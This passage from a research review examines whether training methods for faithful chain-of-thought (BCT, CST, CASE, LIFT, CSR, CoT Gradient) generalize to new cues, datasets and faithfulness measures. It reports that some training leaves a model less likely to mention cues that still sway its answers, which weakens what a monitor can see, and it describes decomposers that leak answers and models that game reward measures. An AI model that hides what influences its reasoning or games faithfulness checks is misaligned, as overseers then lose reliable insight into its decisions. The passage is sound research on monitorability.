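Here A is the correct answer. If the sub-answers raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If a leading sub-question has already raised it to 0.9 and the sub-answer brings it to 0.95, the reward is only about 0.05. However, honest sub-questions about Jessie contain all the numbers, so a capable reader can work out 12 from them alone. For the penalty to work, the reader would have to recognize a stated answer but be unable to do the arithmetic. The same problem arises with factual questions if the reader already knows when the bands formed.

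Juneja and colleagues used a reward that has the opposite effect. One of its five parts gives the decomposer a higher score for repeating nouns and numbers from the question. This helps sub-questions make sense on their own, but in Jessie's problem it would also raise the decomposer's score for mentioning the professor and the 15.

**Altering sub-answers.** An experimenter could change Jessie's first sub-answer from 8 to 6 and check whether the final answer becomes 14. This would expose a decomposer that asks a harmless sub-question about the cost of the crayons and then states the answer in the next sub-question, because changing the cost would not affect the final answer. It would not expose a decomposition that consists only of the leading sub-question. If the decomposer can still access the original problem, it could also correct the 6 when it fills in the second sub-question. Having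 a program insert the sub-answer would prevent this.

### What trained decomposers have shown

In *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, an early distillation study, Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022) trained one small GPT-2 model to write sub-questions and another to answer them, a method they call Socratic CoT. The answering model also received the whole problem. In one example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the last sub-question repeats the original question about the total. The answering model could therefore answer it from the problem alone, without using the earlier steps.

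Wu and colleagues likewise gave the solving model the original question and all the sub-questions in one prompt. Their main finding was that splitting questions is easier to distil than answering them. With GPT-3.5 as the solver, accuracy on GSM8K was 67.0% using the distilled decomposer's sub-questions and 65.1% using GPT-3.5's own. Replacing the solver with a distilled model cut accuracy to 49.0%. Keeping only the training examples whose sub-questions led to the correct final answer, which is a simple way of rewarding the decomposer for accuracy, raised the score with the GPT-3.5 solver slightly, to 67.8%.

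Juneja and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter decomposer by reinforcement learning, with correctness of the final answer as one part of the reward. They kept the solver, an early GPT-3.5 model, fixed. Accuracy on AQuA was 41.6% with ordinary chain of thought, 45.4% when GPT-3.5 wrote the sub-questions without this training, and 54.5% with the trained decomposer. *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* (2024) warns that this kind of training is costly and can be unstable.

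The solver in this experiment answered the sub-questions one after another in a growing prompt and then received the original question again. Juneja and colleagues noticed that it often reached the final answer during the sub-questions and repeated those steps at the end, which suggests it was using the earlier text. Their study measured accuracy, as did those by Shridhar, Wu, Chen, Zenkner and their colleagues, and Wu and colleagues also measured cost. None of the five studies altered the sub-answers or otherwise measured whether the final answer depended on them.

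### Systems that delegate to separate contexts

Newer systems hand parts of long tasks to separate contexts, mainly to work faster or to keep each context short. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can pause its context and open a new one for a sub-question. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same structure, in which the new context starts with only the sub-question and returns only the result to the original context. Like factored decomposition, this isolates the sub-answers, although the model can still see the original question when it uses them. By contrast, the sub-agents in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) share the main agent's earlier context, so they also see any cue in the prompt.

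Some of these systems train only the part that delegates. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned how to delegate from a larger model's examples, with the sub-questions treated as ordinary requests. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator that creates sub-agents and assigns them tasks, but kept the sub-agents frozen. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi K2.5 can use up to 100 sub-agents, and its training measure penalizes delegation that adds activity without real parallel progress. Evidently, an orchestrator can create unnecessary sub-tasks, much as a model can write reasoning that it doesn't use.

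Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, came closest to measuring dependence. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to search the web with sub-agents and rewarded each session (one stretch of work in a single context) by how much it raised the average log-probability of the correct answer's words. With sub-agents available, 27% of sessions raised it before training and 51% did afterwards, compared with 41% after training with a reward based only on the final outcome.

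Accuracy rose from 21.6% to 32.5%, but a model trained without sub-agents reached 31.9% when given them at test time, so training with delegation added little. The session score also measures how informative the results are about the correct answer, not whether the model's answer follows them. If a sub-agent returned a false date, the model might adopt it, check it or ignore it. No study appears to have altered what a sub-agent returns to a trained decomposer and measured how often the final answer changes to match.

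## Do the gains hold for new cues, tasks and datasets?

A trained model can do well on a test because it has learned to use or report its reasoning in general, or because the test resembles its training data. Researchers distinguish these explanations by testing on unseen material. The tests closest to the training data use new questions with the same cues. More distant ones use new datasets, new kinds of cue, cues that argue against an answer, and changes to the question that involve no cue. Gupta and colleagues recommend that papers on consistency training state whether "held-out" means new questions or new kinds of cue.

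### New datasets

Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), which rewards reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's other answers, carried over well to new datasets. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with cues. They then measured how well a monitor that read the reasoning could detect the influence of cues on three other datasets. These are the G-mean scores:

| Dataset | Before training | After training | Gain |
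|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 51.0% | 79.1% | 28 points |
| ARC (school science) | 54.7% | 89.8% | 35 points |
| ETHICS (everyday moral questions) | 35.8% | 63.6% | 28 points |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 24.7% | 71.8% | 47 points |

The gains on new datasets were as large as on MMLU, but on two of them the model started and finished with lower scores than on MMLU. All the questions had two options, so the datasets differ mainly in subject matter. In another run, training gpt-oss-120b on ARC barely changed its accuracy on harder science questions that benefit from written reasoning (90.2% before, 90.1% after).

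Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches a model to respond as if the cue were absent. The main GPT-3.5-Turbo test used only datasets outside the training data, so BCT also works on new datasets when the cue stays the same. Imran and colleagues found smaller reductions when they trained two other models on LogiQA and HellaSwag and tested them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They suspect the jump in difficulty weakened the effect, but they didn't test this.

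### CASE on a dataset it was not trained on

CASE combines fine-tuning with a mask that hides the question from the answer. Wang and colleagues trained three models on ARC-Challenge and tested them on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. They also trained on the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA and tested on the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Easy. The combined faithfulness score averaged 0.650 for CASE and 0.366 for the untrained models. Three earlier fine-tuning methods scored no higher than the untrained models. DUᶜ, which fine-tunes on reasoning selected as faithful, averaged 0.310. FoCus, which trains models to list a problem's conditions first, averaged 0.328, and FRODO averaged 0.365.

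The printed FoCus score of 0.332 for the DeepSeek model on OpenBookQA appears to be wrong, because the four test results give a combined score of 0.540. Correcting it raises the FoCus average to about 0.363, still slightly below that of the untrained models.

Even on the two datasets used for training, the three earlier methods beat the untrained model in only 4 of 18 comparisons. There were few gains to transfer, so these averages do not show that the gains failed to transfer. FRODO improved Llama-3.1-8B on both unseen datasets, from 0.366 to 0.589 on OpenBookQA and from 0.165 to 0.315 on ARC-Easy, but it lowered the scores of the other two models. Training Qwen3-8B with FRODO on StrategyQA also cut its accuracy on ARC-Easy from 96% to 67%.

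The CASE result is hard to call learned transfer, because the mask stays on during the test. The mask works on any dataset, with or without training. The results on ARC-Easy show how much it contributes:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no mask | 0.165 | 0.279 | 0.401 |
| Untrained, with mask | 0.627 | 0.580 | 0.647 |
| CASE trained on StrategyQA | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.696 |
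| CASE trained on ARC-Easy | 0.646 | 0.637 | 0.674 |

On average, switching on the mask raised the score by 0.34 and training on StrategyQA added another 0.03, though the training slightly lowered Llama's score. The best sign of learned transfer comes from the DeepSeek model. Compared with the mask alone, training on StrategyQA reduced the share of its answers that changed with the question from 6.4% to 2.6% and raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 85.2%.

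The researchers did not test the trained models on a new dataset with the mask off, which they would need to do to measure learned transfer. A large effect would be surprising, because when they trained on ARC-Easy itself and left the mask off, the three models averaged 0.266, slightly below the 0.282 of the untrained models.

### Eight cues that BCT did not train on

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on one cue, a user's suggested answer, and tested it on eight other influences. Most of the figures below show how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer with the influence than without it. For "Are you sure?" and answer position, they show how often the model changed its answer.

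| Influence | Original | Self-training control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's earlier turn | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black square beside an option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34% | 33% | 25% |
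| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Position of the answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Reported average | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The average fell by 37%, compared with 86% for the trained cue. The self-training control accounts for about a third of the average drop and more than half of the drop for the black squares.

Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in which influences BCT weakened. Similarity to the trained cue is a poor predictor of how much BCT reduces an influence's effect. A wrong label and a planted answer both present a particular option as correct, but BCT reduced the effect of the label by 71% and of the planted answer by only 26%. Asking "Are you sure?" suggests no option and pushes the model away from its own answer, yet BCT reduced its effect by 66%.

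They offer explanations for the two weakest results. An argument may lead the model to copy flawed steps, whereas most other cues draw it towards an option, which would explain why practice at ignoring suggestions helps so little against arguments. But when Imran and colleagues used BCT to train two models directly on arguments, it reduced the influence of arguments on both.

The model may have learned to ignore added text, since every biased prompt in the training data contains an extra remark. That might not help with answer position, which involves no added text. The measure of position bias may also hide some improvement. The researchers had the model choose between two responses, swapped the order of the responses, and counted any change of choice as bias. A model with no firm preference would therefore score badly even if position had no systematic effect on its choices.

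Varied wording helped the training transfer. When the researchers trained with a single version of the suggestion, the average reduction on unseen influences fell from 37% to 20%, compared with 12% for the control. Written reasoning in the training data mattered less, since training only on answers still gave a 30% reduction.

### Retests on other models

Later experiments found less consistent transfer. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with four consistency methods and tested it on five unseen kinds of cue. The table shows how far each method lowered the share of known answers that a wrong cue could overturn:

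| Method | Trained cue | Unseen cues |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 20 points | 0.05 points |
| Matching hidden states | 32 points | 10 points |
| Matching attention | 28 points | 7 points |
| Rate matching | 51 points | 23 points |

BCT barely transferred here. But the models answered without reasoning, and the researchers always placed the training cue before the question, whereas Chua and colleagues varied its position. The training settings also matter. In Gemma-2-2B, the method that transferred best to unseen cues was a version of BCT that trained only on the response text, left out the general instruction data and used a learning rate ten times higher.

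Rate matching, which rewards the model for giving the cued answer no more often with the cue than without it, also transferred well in Gemma, but partly because the trained model favoured the answer D. It chose D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model with this preference will often seem to resist cues towards other letters. After a correction for the preference, rate matching was about as good as BCT on unseen cues in Gemma and still clearly better in Llama.

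Imran and colleagues ran a similar comparison with written reasoning, training on arguments for a wrong answer. In Llama, BCT and rate matching reduced the average influence of five unseen cues by about the same amount. In GPT-OSS-20B, only rate matching reduced it. BCT failed there mainly because it made the model more likely to stand by a wrong answer planted in its earlier turn. This was the only unseen cue that spans two turns.

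BCT's suppression of mentions, by contrast, carried over to unseen cues in both models. For GPT-OSS-20B, this is worse for a monitor than no transfer, because the model mentioned the cues less often even though, on average, they kept their influence on its answers. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any unseen cue, and in GPT-OSS-20B it increased them on average.

### The trained cue in a new place

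Even moving a cue within the prompt can limit transfer. Gupta and colleagues moved their cues from before the question to the end of the prompt. Matching hidden states or attention then removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong cues in either model, and BCT made Llama follow these cues more than it had before training. Moving the cues affected rate matching in Llama much less.

When the cue's position varied during training, BCT also worked for cues at the end of the prompt in both models. In Llama, however, this change halved the benefit for cues placed before the question, where BCT had worked best.

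### Reporting unseen cues

Hase and Potts trained with six cues and kept six others for testing. The test cues were weaker, changing gpt-oss-120b's answers to MMLU questions 16% of the time, compared with 35% for the training cues. After CST with rewritten reasoning, the monitor's G-mean on the unseen cues was 81%. It levelled off at about 67% with pure reinforcement learning on the same reward.

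They do not explain the difference. The rewriting model may describe the cue's influence in much the same way for every cue, so the trained model learns a pattern it can apply to new ones. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce such statements when the model produces them itself, and it may settle on wording that works for particular training cues. Verbalization fine-tuning also transferred somewhat, raising disclosure of cues it had not trained on even before reinforcement learning.

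Larger models benefited more from CST. On unseen cues, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B-A22B both started with a G-mean of 35%, and training raised the smaller model to 61% and the larger one to 70%. The trend is not smooth, because the largest model did not clearly beat Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reported real influence more often but also claimed influence that wasn't there more often. Three models from one family are weak evidence about how well CST works at the scale of current systems.

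### Hints that appear only in the test

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any cues, using reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems called DAPO-Math, and added wrong hints only during testing. They compared standard training with CoT Gradient, which limits weight updates to the reasoning positions. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often.

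In responses that followed a hint, the reasoning revealed the hint less and less during standard training. With CoT Gradient, open acknowledgement stayed stable and implicit mention rose to about 90%. This is the most demanding of the cue tests because nothing in the training data resembled a hint.

The 90% figure may be weak evidence because, as in the arithmetic experiment, an implicit mention probably means only that the hinted number appears in the reasoning. A model that follows a hint would write that number anyway when it states its answer. Open acknowledgement is better evidence, and on that measure CoT Gradient prevented a decline but did not bring a clear improvement. On DAPO-Math, the researchers compared only this one of their four methods with standard training.

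### Cues that argue against an answer

CST did poorly on dissuading cues, such as a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect. Such cues changed Qwen3-235B-A22B's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as persuading cues did (22%). Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for persuading cues but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones.

Hase and Potts trained and tested the model on the same four dissuading cues. It reached a perfect score on the training questions, but the gains did not transfer to the test questions, which is the easiest test of transfer. They describe this as a failure to generalize to dissuading cues, but the experiment does not show whether training on persuading cues helps with dissuading ones.

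One suggested explanation is that language models handle negation badly. But with only two options, calling A incorrect amounts to calling B correct, and the model often acted on that information. The simulator predicted every answer correctly on the training questions, so it could interpret the model's reports. The model may have memorized which of its training answers had changed without learning to recognize the same influence on new questions.

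Most training cues point to wrong answers, but new cues may point to right ones. Consistency training weakens the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent this with two versions of BCT whose targets depended on whether the cue was correct. Both preserved more of the influence of correct cues but protected less against wrong ones. In Gemma, ordinary BCT reduced correct-cue following by 1.26 points for every point it reduced wrong-cue following. The version that used correct labels lowered this ratio to 1.06, still far above the 0.5 that the researchers had set as their threshold for a selective method.

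### Changes without a cue

Hase and Potts trained separate models on cues and on general changes to the question. They report no transfer between the two but give no figures.

The two kinds of training may teach different skills, since reporting a cue only requires a model to notice text that looks like a hint and judge whether it determined the answer. Training on changed questions also improved results on new questions of the same kind only slightly, so there was little gain to carry over to cues. Hase and Potts conclude that such training may need a wide variety of data to cover the situations that matter.

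### Agents and realistic tasks

All of these transfer tests use short questions with a single answer, mostly multiple-choice. Hase and Potts acknowledge that their cues are somewhat artificial and not tied to a specific threat. People increasingly use models as agents that take many actions in a row, where the prompt may have a stronger direct effect on the answer. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) studies agents with long prompts that are trained on reasoning data, and notes that these prompts already contain much of the information needed to predict the next action. It also describes weak performance outside the training tasks as a central problem for agents, and cites conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning helps.

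A test for agents would also have to check whether their decisions follow from their reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents carry out the decisions they state but fail to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. Checking only that their actions match their stated decisions would miss this failure. Training in this area sometimes has a different goal. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trains agents that operate phone apps to be faithful to the evidence on the screen, which is separate from whether their actions depend on their stated reasoning.

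Models in real use also go through further training, which could undo the gains. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their consistency-trained models for 125 steps on ordinary instructions, and all of them followed cues more afterwards. The original model did too, and in Gemma any increase beyond the original model's was within the variation between runs.

No study appears to have tested how models trained with BCT, CST, CASE or CoT Gradient behave as agents. A test could put a misleading recommendation in a web page or a tool's output, compare the agent's actions with and without it, and check whether the agent discloses any effect in its reasoning.

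## Do the gains hold on other measures of faithfulness?

A method can work on new questions and new cues and still improve results on only one test of faithfulness. Training usually rewards a particular response to a particular alteration of the reasoning, and researchers often measure success with the same alteration. For example, a model trained to change its answer when an arithmetic sign is wrong could learn to detect wrong signs. It would do well when someone swaps a plus for a minus, but might keep its answer if someone deleted half its reasoning.

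Training can improve one measure of faithfulness and worsen another. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) made models follow the trained cue less, but in the experiment by Imran and colleagues it also made them mention the cue less often when the cue did change their answers. Results on a second measure are therefore more informative the less that measure resembles the one used in training.

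### LIFT on static edits and truncation

LIFT replaces a reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, has the model write a new continuation, and trains on the result. Its main score uses the same procedure. Swaroop and colleagues also computed two scores that they did not train on. For the static score, they replaced the step but kept the rest of the original reasoning. For the truncation score, they removed the step and everything after it. All three scores are the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. These are the averages over three models and three test sets:

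| Score | Comparison model | LIFT |
|---|---|---|
| New continuation (as in training) | 0.51 | 1.09 |
| Static edit | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Truncation | 1.87 | 3.00 |

Both extra scores rose for every model on every test set. The static test closely resembles the training, since it uses the same collection of facts and the same rewriting procedure. Swaroop and colleagues point out that it is also insensitive to early steps when the last step calculates the answer.

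Truncation is better evidence because it adds nothing to the text, so a model cannot raise its score by reacting to odd sentences. But the comparison model may exaggerate the gain. Cutting the reasoning at its first step leaves only the question, and the comparison model had been trained on 3,000 examples to answer from the question alone. Swaroop and colleagues concede that all three scores are proxies and that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is.

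### Rewarding causal importance or sufficiency

The two measures used by Yu and colleagues have less in common. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how the model behaves when researchers cut its reasoning short, while Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a second model can answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

Rewarding either SR or CIR generally raised the other. This result is meaningful because the two measures do not simply rise together with accuracy. Across the 40 puzzles with outcome-only training, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in SR (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the link with CIR was weak (0.17) and not statistically significant.

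A model could raise SR by copying the question into its text instead of reasoning. If it writes only that Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each, the second model can work out the answer, 12, with or without seeing the question, and the text scores 1. The gains remained under the stricter version of SR, which deletes restatements of the question, so copying does not explain them.

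This is the best evidence that a gain can carry over to a different kind of measure, but it doesn't show that the model used all of the text it wrote. Twenty lines of padding followed by one complete calculation could score well on both measures if the model can't solve the problem without writing out its work.

### New kinds of edit

Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR) trains a model to change its answer when an edit breaks its reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested it on kinds of edit that it had not seen in training. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that changed:

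| Test set | Edited in training | Edited in the test | Ordinary fine-tuning | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | arithmetic signs | comparison signs | 12.3% | 71.4% |
| GSM8K | arithmetic signs | "all" and "some" | 8.7% | 64.2% |
| HotpotQA | names | "before" and "after" | 15.6% | 76.8% |
| HotpotQA | names | causal connectives | 18.2% | 73.5% |

On the main measure, CSR scored 85.1% on GSM8K and 84.6% on HotpotQA. With the new edits, its scores were 14 to 21 points lower on GSM8K and 8 to 11 points lower on HotpotQA, but it kept most of its gain.

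However, the test is nearly the same as the original. Both alter a sign or a few words in the reasoning and count any change in the answer. Some of the new edits also don't imply a different answer. For example, changing "20 − 8 = 12" to "20 − 8 > 12" makes the line false but doesn't give the model another number to report.

As on GSM8K, the results are more reassuring on the test with harmless rewordings. With CSR, 94.3% of correct HotpotQA answers stayed correct after a rewording, compared with 78.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. All of these figures come from the early version of the paper. The later version attributes the early version's main results to a different procedure.

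### Following the reasoning without needing it

CASE shows what can happen when the second test differs more from the training. Wang and colleagues trained three models on four benchmarks and tested the effect of training without the mask. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the scores were:

| Test | Better score | Untrained | Training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes with swapped reasoning | higher | 0.85 | 0.98 |
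| Answer changes with swapped question | lower | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Answer changes when dots replace the reasoning | higher | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Early answering (truncation) | higher | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Scores on both swap tests, which resemble the training data, improved in all twelve combinations. The filler score fell in eight of the twelve, and the early-answering score fell in five.

FRODO, which also trains on counterfactual reasoning, produced similarly mixed results when Wang and colleagues ran it on StrategyQA. The swapped-reasoning score rose from 0.61–0.73 to at least 0.96 across the three models. The filler score fell from 0.71–0.93 to 0.29–0.44, and the early-answering score also fell in every model. On ARC-Challenge, FRODO raised the filler score for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.14 to 0.48 but lowered it for the other two models.

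These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Suppose a model answers 14 when its reasoning says that Jessie's crayons cost 6 dollars, and answers 12 when it sees only dots. It follows its reasoning when there is some, so it gets full marks on the swap test, but it can also solve the problem from the question alone, so it gets none on the filler test. Counterfactual pairs train the model to follow its reasoning, but they don't stop it from also learning to answer without any.

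Different uses call for different properties. Someone who wants to correct a model by editing its reasoning needs the model to follow the edited text. Someone monitoring the model also benefits if it needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, because a model that can reach its answer without writing anything can also reach it while writing something misleading.

### An earlier attempt with limited success

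In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Ley and colleagues (2024) had already tried to make models' reasoning more faithful, with limited success. They used fine-tuning, examples in the prompt, and activation editing, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs. Wang and colleagues, who describe only the fine-tuning, also report that it brought little improvement.

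They reran that fine-tuning, which they call DUᶜ, on their own tests. ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA give six combinations of model and benchmark. Swapping the question changed fewer answers in all six, though in one the difference was only 0.382 against 0.380. The filler score fell in five and stayed the same in the sixth. The combined score also fell in five, and the largest drop was from 0.598 to 0.433, for Qwen3-8B on StrategyQA.

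Wang and colleagues were testing a competing method, so their figures may understate how well this one works. But the result fits the theory, since a model can learn the answers in such examples from the question alone.

### Can the measures be trusted?

When two measures disagree, one of them may be faulty. Wang and colleagues chose the filler and early-answering tests as their main measures because *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) found them among the most reliable. If they are among the most reliable here too, CASE's training stage failed to improve results on the tests that deserve the most weight.

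A test that is reliable in general can still mislead for a particular model. With the untrained Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, replacing the reasoning with dots changed 54% of the answers. The early-answering score was only 0.021, even though that test includes a run with no reasoning. If removing the reasoning had also changed 54% of the answers, that run alone would have raised the score to about 0.07 for a four-sentence text. The dots therefore apparently changed more answers than removing the reasoning did. After CASE's training, the filler score fell to 0.044, but part of that drop may have occurred only because the model became less sensitive to dots.

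Jia and colleagues tried to validate their measures by checking which ones ranked Qwen3-8B above DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, as hint disclosure had. Qwen3-8B had scored 89.4% on hint disclosure, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B had scored 54.3%.

The gains held on three other measures. The first is how much uncertainty about the answer remains when a separate model reads only the reasoning. The other two use gradients, which show how strongly a small change at each token would affect the loss on the answer. They measure the prompt's share and the reasoning's share of the total.

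The measure that ranked the models the wrong way round compares the answer probabilities with and without access to the reasoning:

KL(p(A | Q, R), p(A | Q))

A larger divergence is supposed to mean that the reasoning is more necessary, but the divergence was smaller for Qwen3-8B. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is unreliable on its own. The ranking alone does not show that, since a model can disclose a hint without needing its written reasoning. And with two models, a measure would give the expected order half the time by chance.

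They found a second problem that doesn't depend on disclosure. In a model trained on code repair, the divergence used to measure completeness varied strongly and irregularly with how certain the model was of its answer. For example, with two possible answers, the divergence is 0.04 if hiding the question lowers the probability of an answer from 0.90 to 0.80, but 0.10 if it lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.90, which is almost the same drop. Reinforcement learning tends to make models more certain, so this score can change during training even if the direct route does not.

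Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures, which also have a weakness. These measures add up the gradients over all tokens, so longer reasoning gets a larger share of the total. If every token matters equally, 100 tokens of reasoning after a 100-token prompt account for half of the total, and 300 tokens account for three quarters. A training method that makes the reasoning longer could raise this score without making any part of the reasoning more important.

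The training methods don't reward any measure of faithfulness, so every measure tests transfer. The results mostly agree across measures, but the methods rank differently. On code repair, the update mask and FACT gave the reasoning the largest share of the gradient, although CoT Gradient had revealed the cheating most consistently. On mathematics, CoT Gradient improved all three measures.

A sensitivity score also depends on whether the edits change words that matter. In a controlled experiment, Akter and colleagues deliberately misidentified some of the operators, and their measure fell from 0.85 with no errors to 0.73 with 20% errors and 0.48 with 50%. Scores from studies that use different editing methods are therefore not comparable, and a low score on a new kind of edit may reflect poor edits.

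### The results compared

The table lists what each method trained on and how it did elsewhere. "None" means that the training used no test of faithfulness directly.

| Method | Trained test | Other tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | irrelevant fact, new continuation | static edit, truncation | both rose in all nine comparisons |
| CIR reward | truncation | sufficiency | generally rose |
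| SR reward | second model with and without the question | truncation (CIR), stricter sufficiency | generally rose |
| CSR | swapped signs or names | other signs and words | 64% to 77% of answers changed, against about 85% |
| CASE without its mask | counterfactual reasoning, misleading cues | filler, early answering | fell in 8 and 5 of 12 comparisons |
| FRODO | counterfactual reasoning | filler, early answering on StrategyQA | both fell in all three models |
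| DUᶜ | none | combined score on two benchmarks | fell in 5 of 6 comparisons |
| CoT Gradient | none | disclosure, gradient measures | mostly improved |
| BCT | resisting a cue | mentioning the cue | fell |

Apart from those of the two rewards and CoT Gradient, most of the successes are on tests similar to the training. The table cannot show which method transfers best because its rows come from different models, questions and comparison groups. Only the three methods that Wang and colleagues ran on the same models can be compared directly.

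### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair comparison would apply several methods to the same base model, with the same questions and a similar amount of training. The methods could include counterfactual pairs, operator swaps, LIFT, the CIR and SR rewards, CoT Gradient and simulator training. The comparison would also need two controls, the untrained model and a model fine-tuned on its own unaltered reasoning and answers. The second control would show how much of any gain comes from further training alone.

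Researchers would then give every model every test: truncation, filler, swapped reasoning, swapped questions, harmless rewording, disclosure of cues and prediction by a simulator. For swapped reasoning, they should count how often the new answer matches what the altered text implies. They should report unreadable answers separately instead of counting them as changes. They should also rerun each question with nothing altered, because answers sometimes change by chance when models generate words with some randomness, as in Wang and colleagues' tests.

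One measure has to stay out of training. For methods that use rewards, researchers could reward all the measures but one, test on the one left out, and repeat with a different measure held back each time. The held-back measure should differ in kind from the rest. For example, early answering shouldn't be the held-back measure if the reward includes truncation, because the two are the same test.

The measures could be checked on models whose answers are known in advance to depend, or not depend, on their reasoning. A program could attach reasoning from unrelated questions to answers that a model gives directly, so the answers could not depend on that reasoning. A predictor given only the reasoning text, by contrast, would have no other input. A measure of dependence that could not distinguish these two cases would not be worth training on.

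The compute required seems manageable. Swaroop and colleagues needed about 100 GPU-hours for all their main experiments, and Akter and colleagues needed 147 to train a 13-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. If the other methods need about as much, seven of them would take roughly a thousand GPU-hours per run, not counting the rounds that hold back different measures.

If the held-back measure rose about as much as the others, the training would have made answers depend more on the reasoning in general. If it rose only when the reward included a similar test, the model would have learned to pass that kind of test. If scores rose on the swapped-reasoning test but not on the filler or truncation tests, the model would have learned to follow its reasoning but still would not need it to reach its answers.
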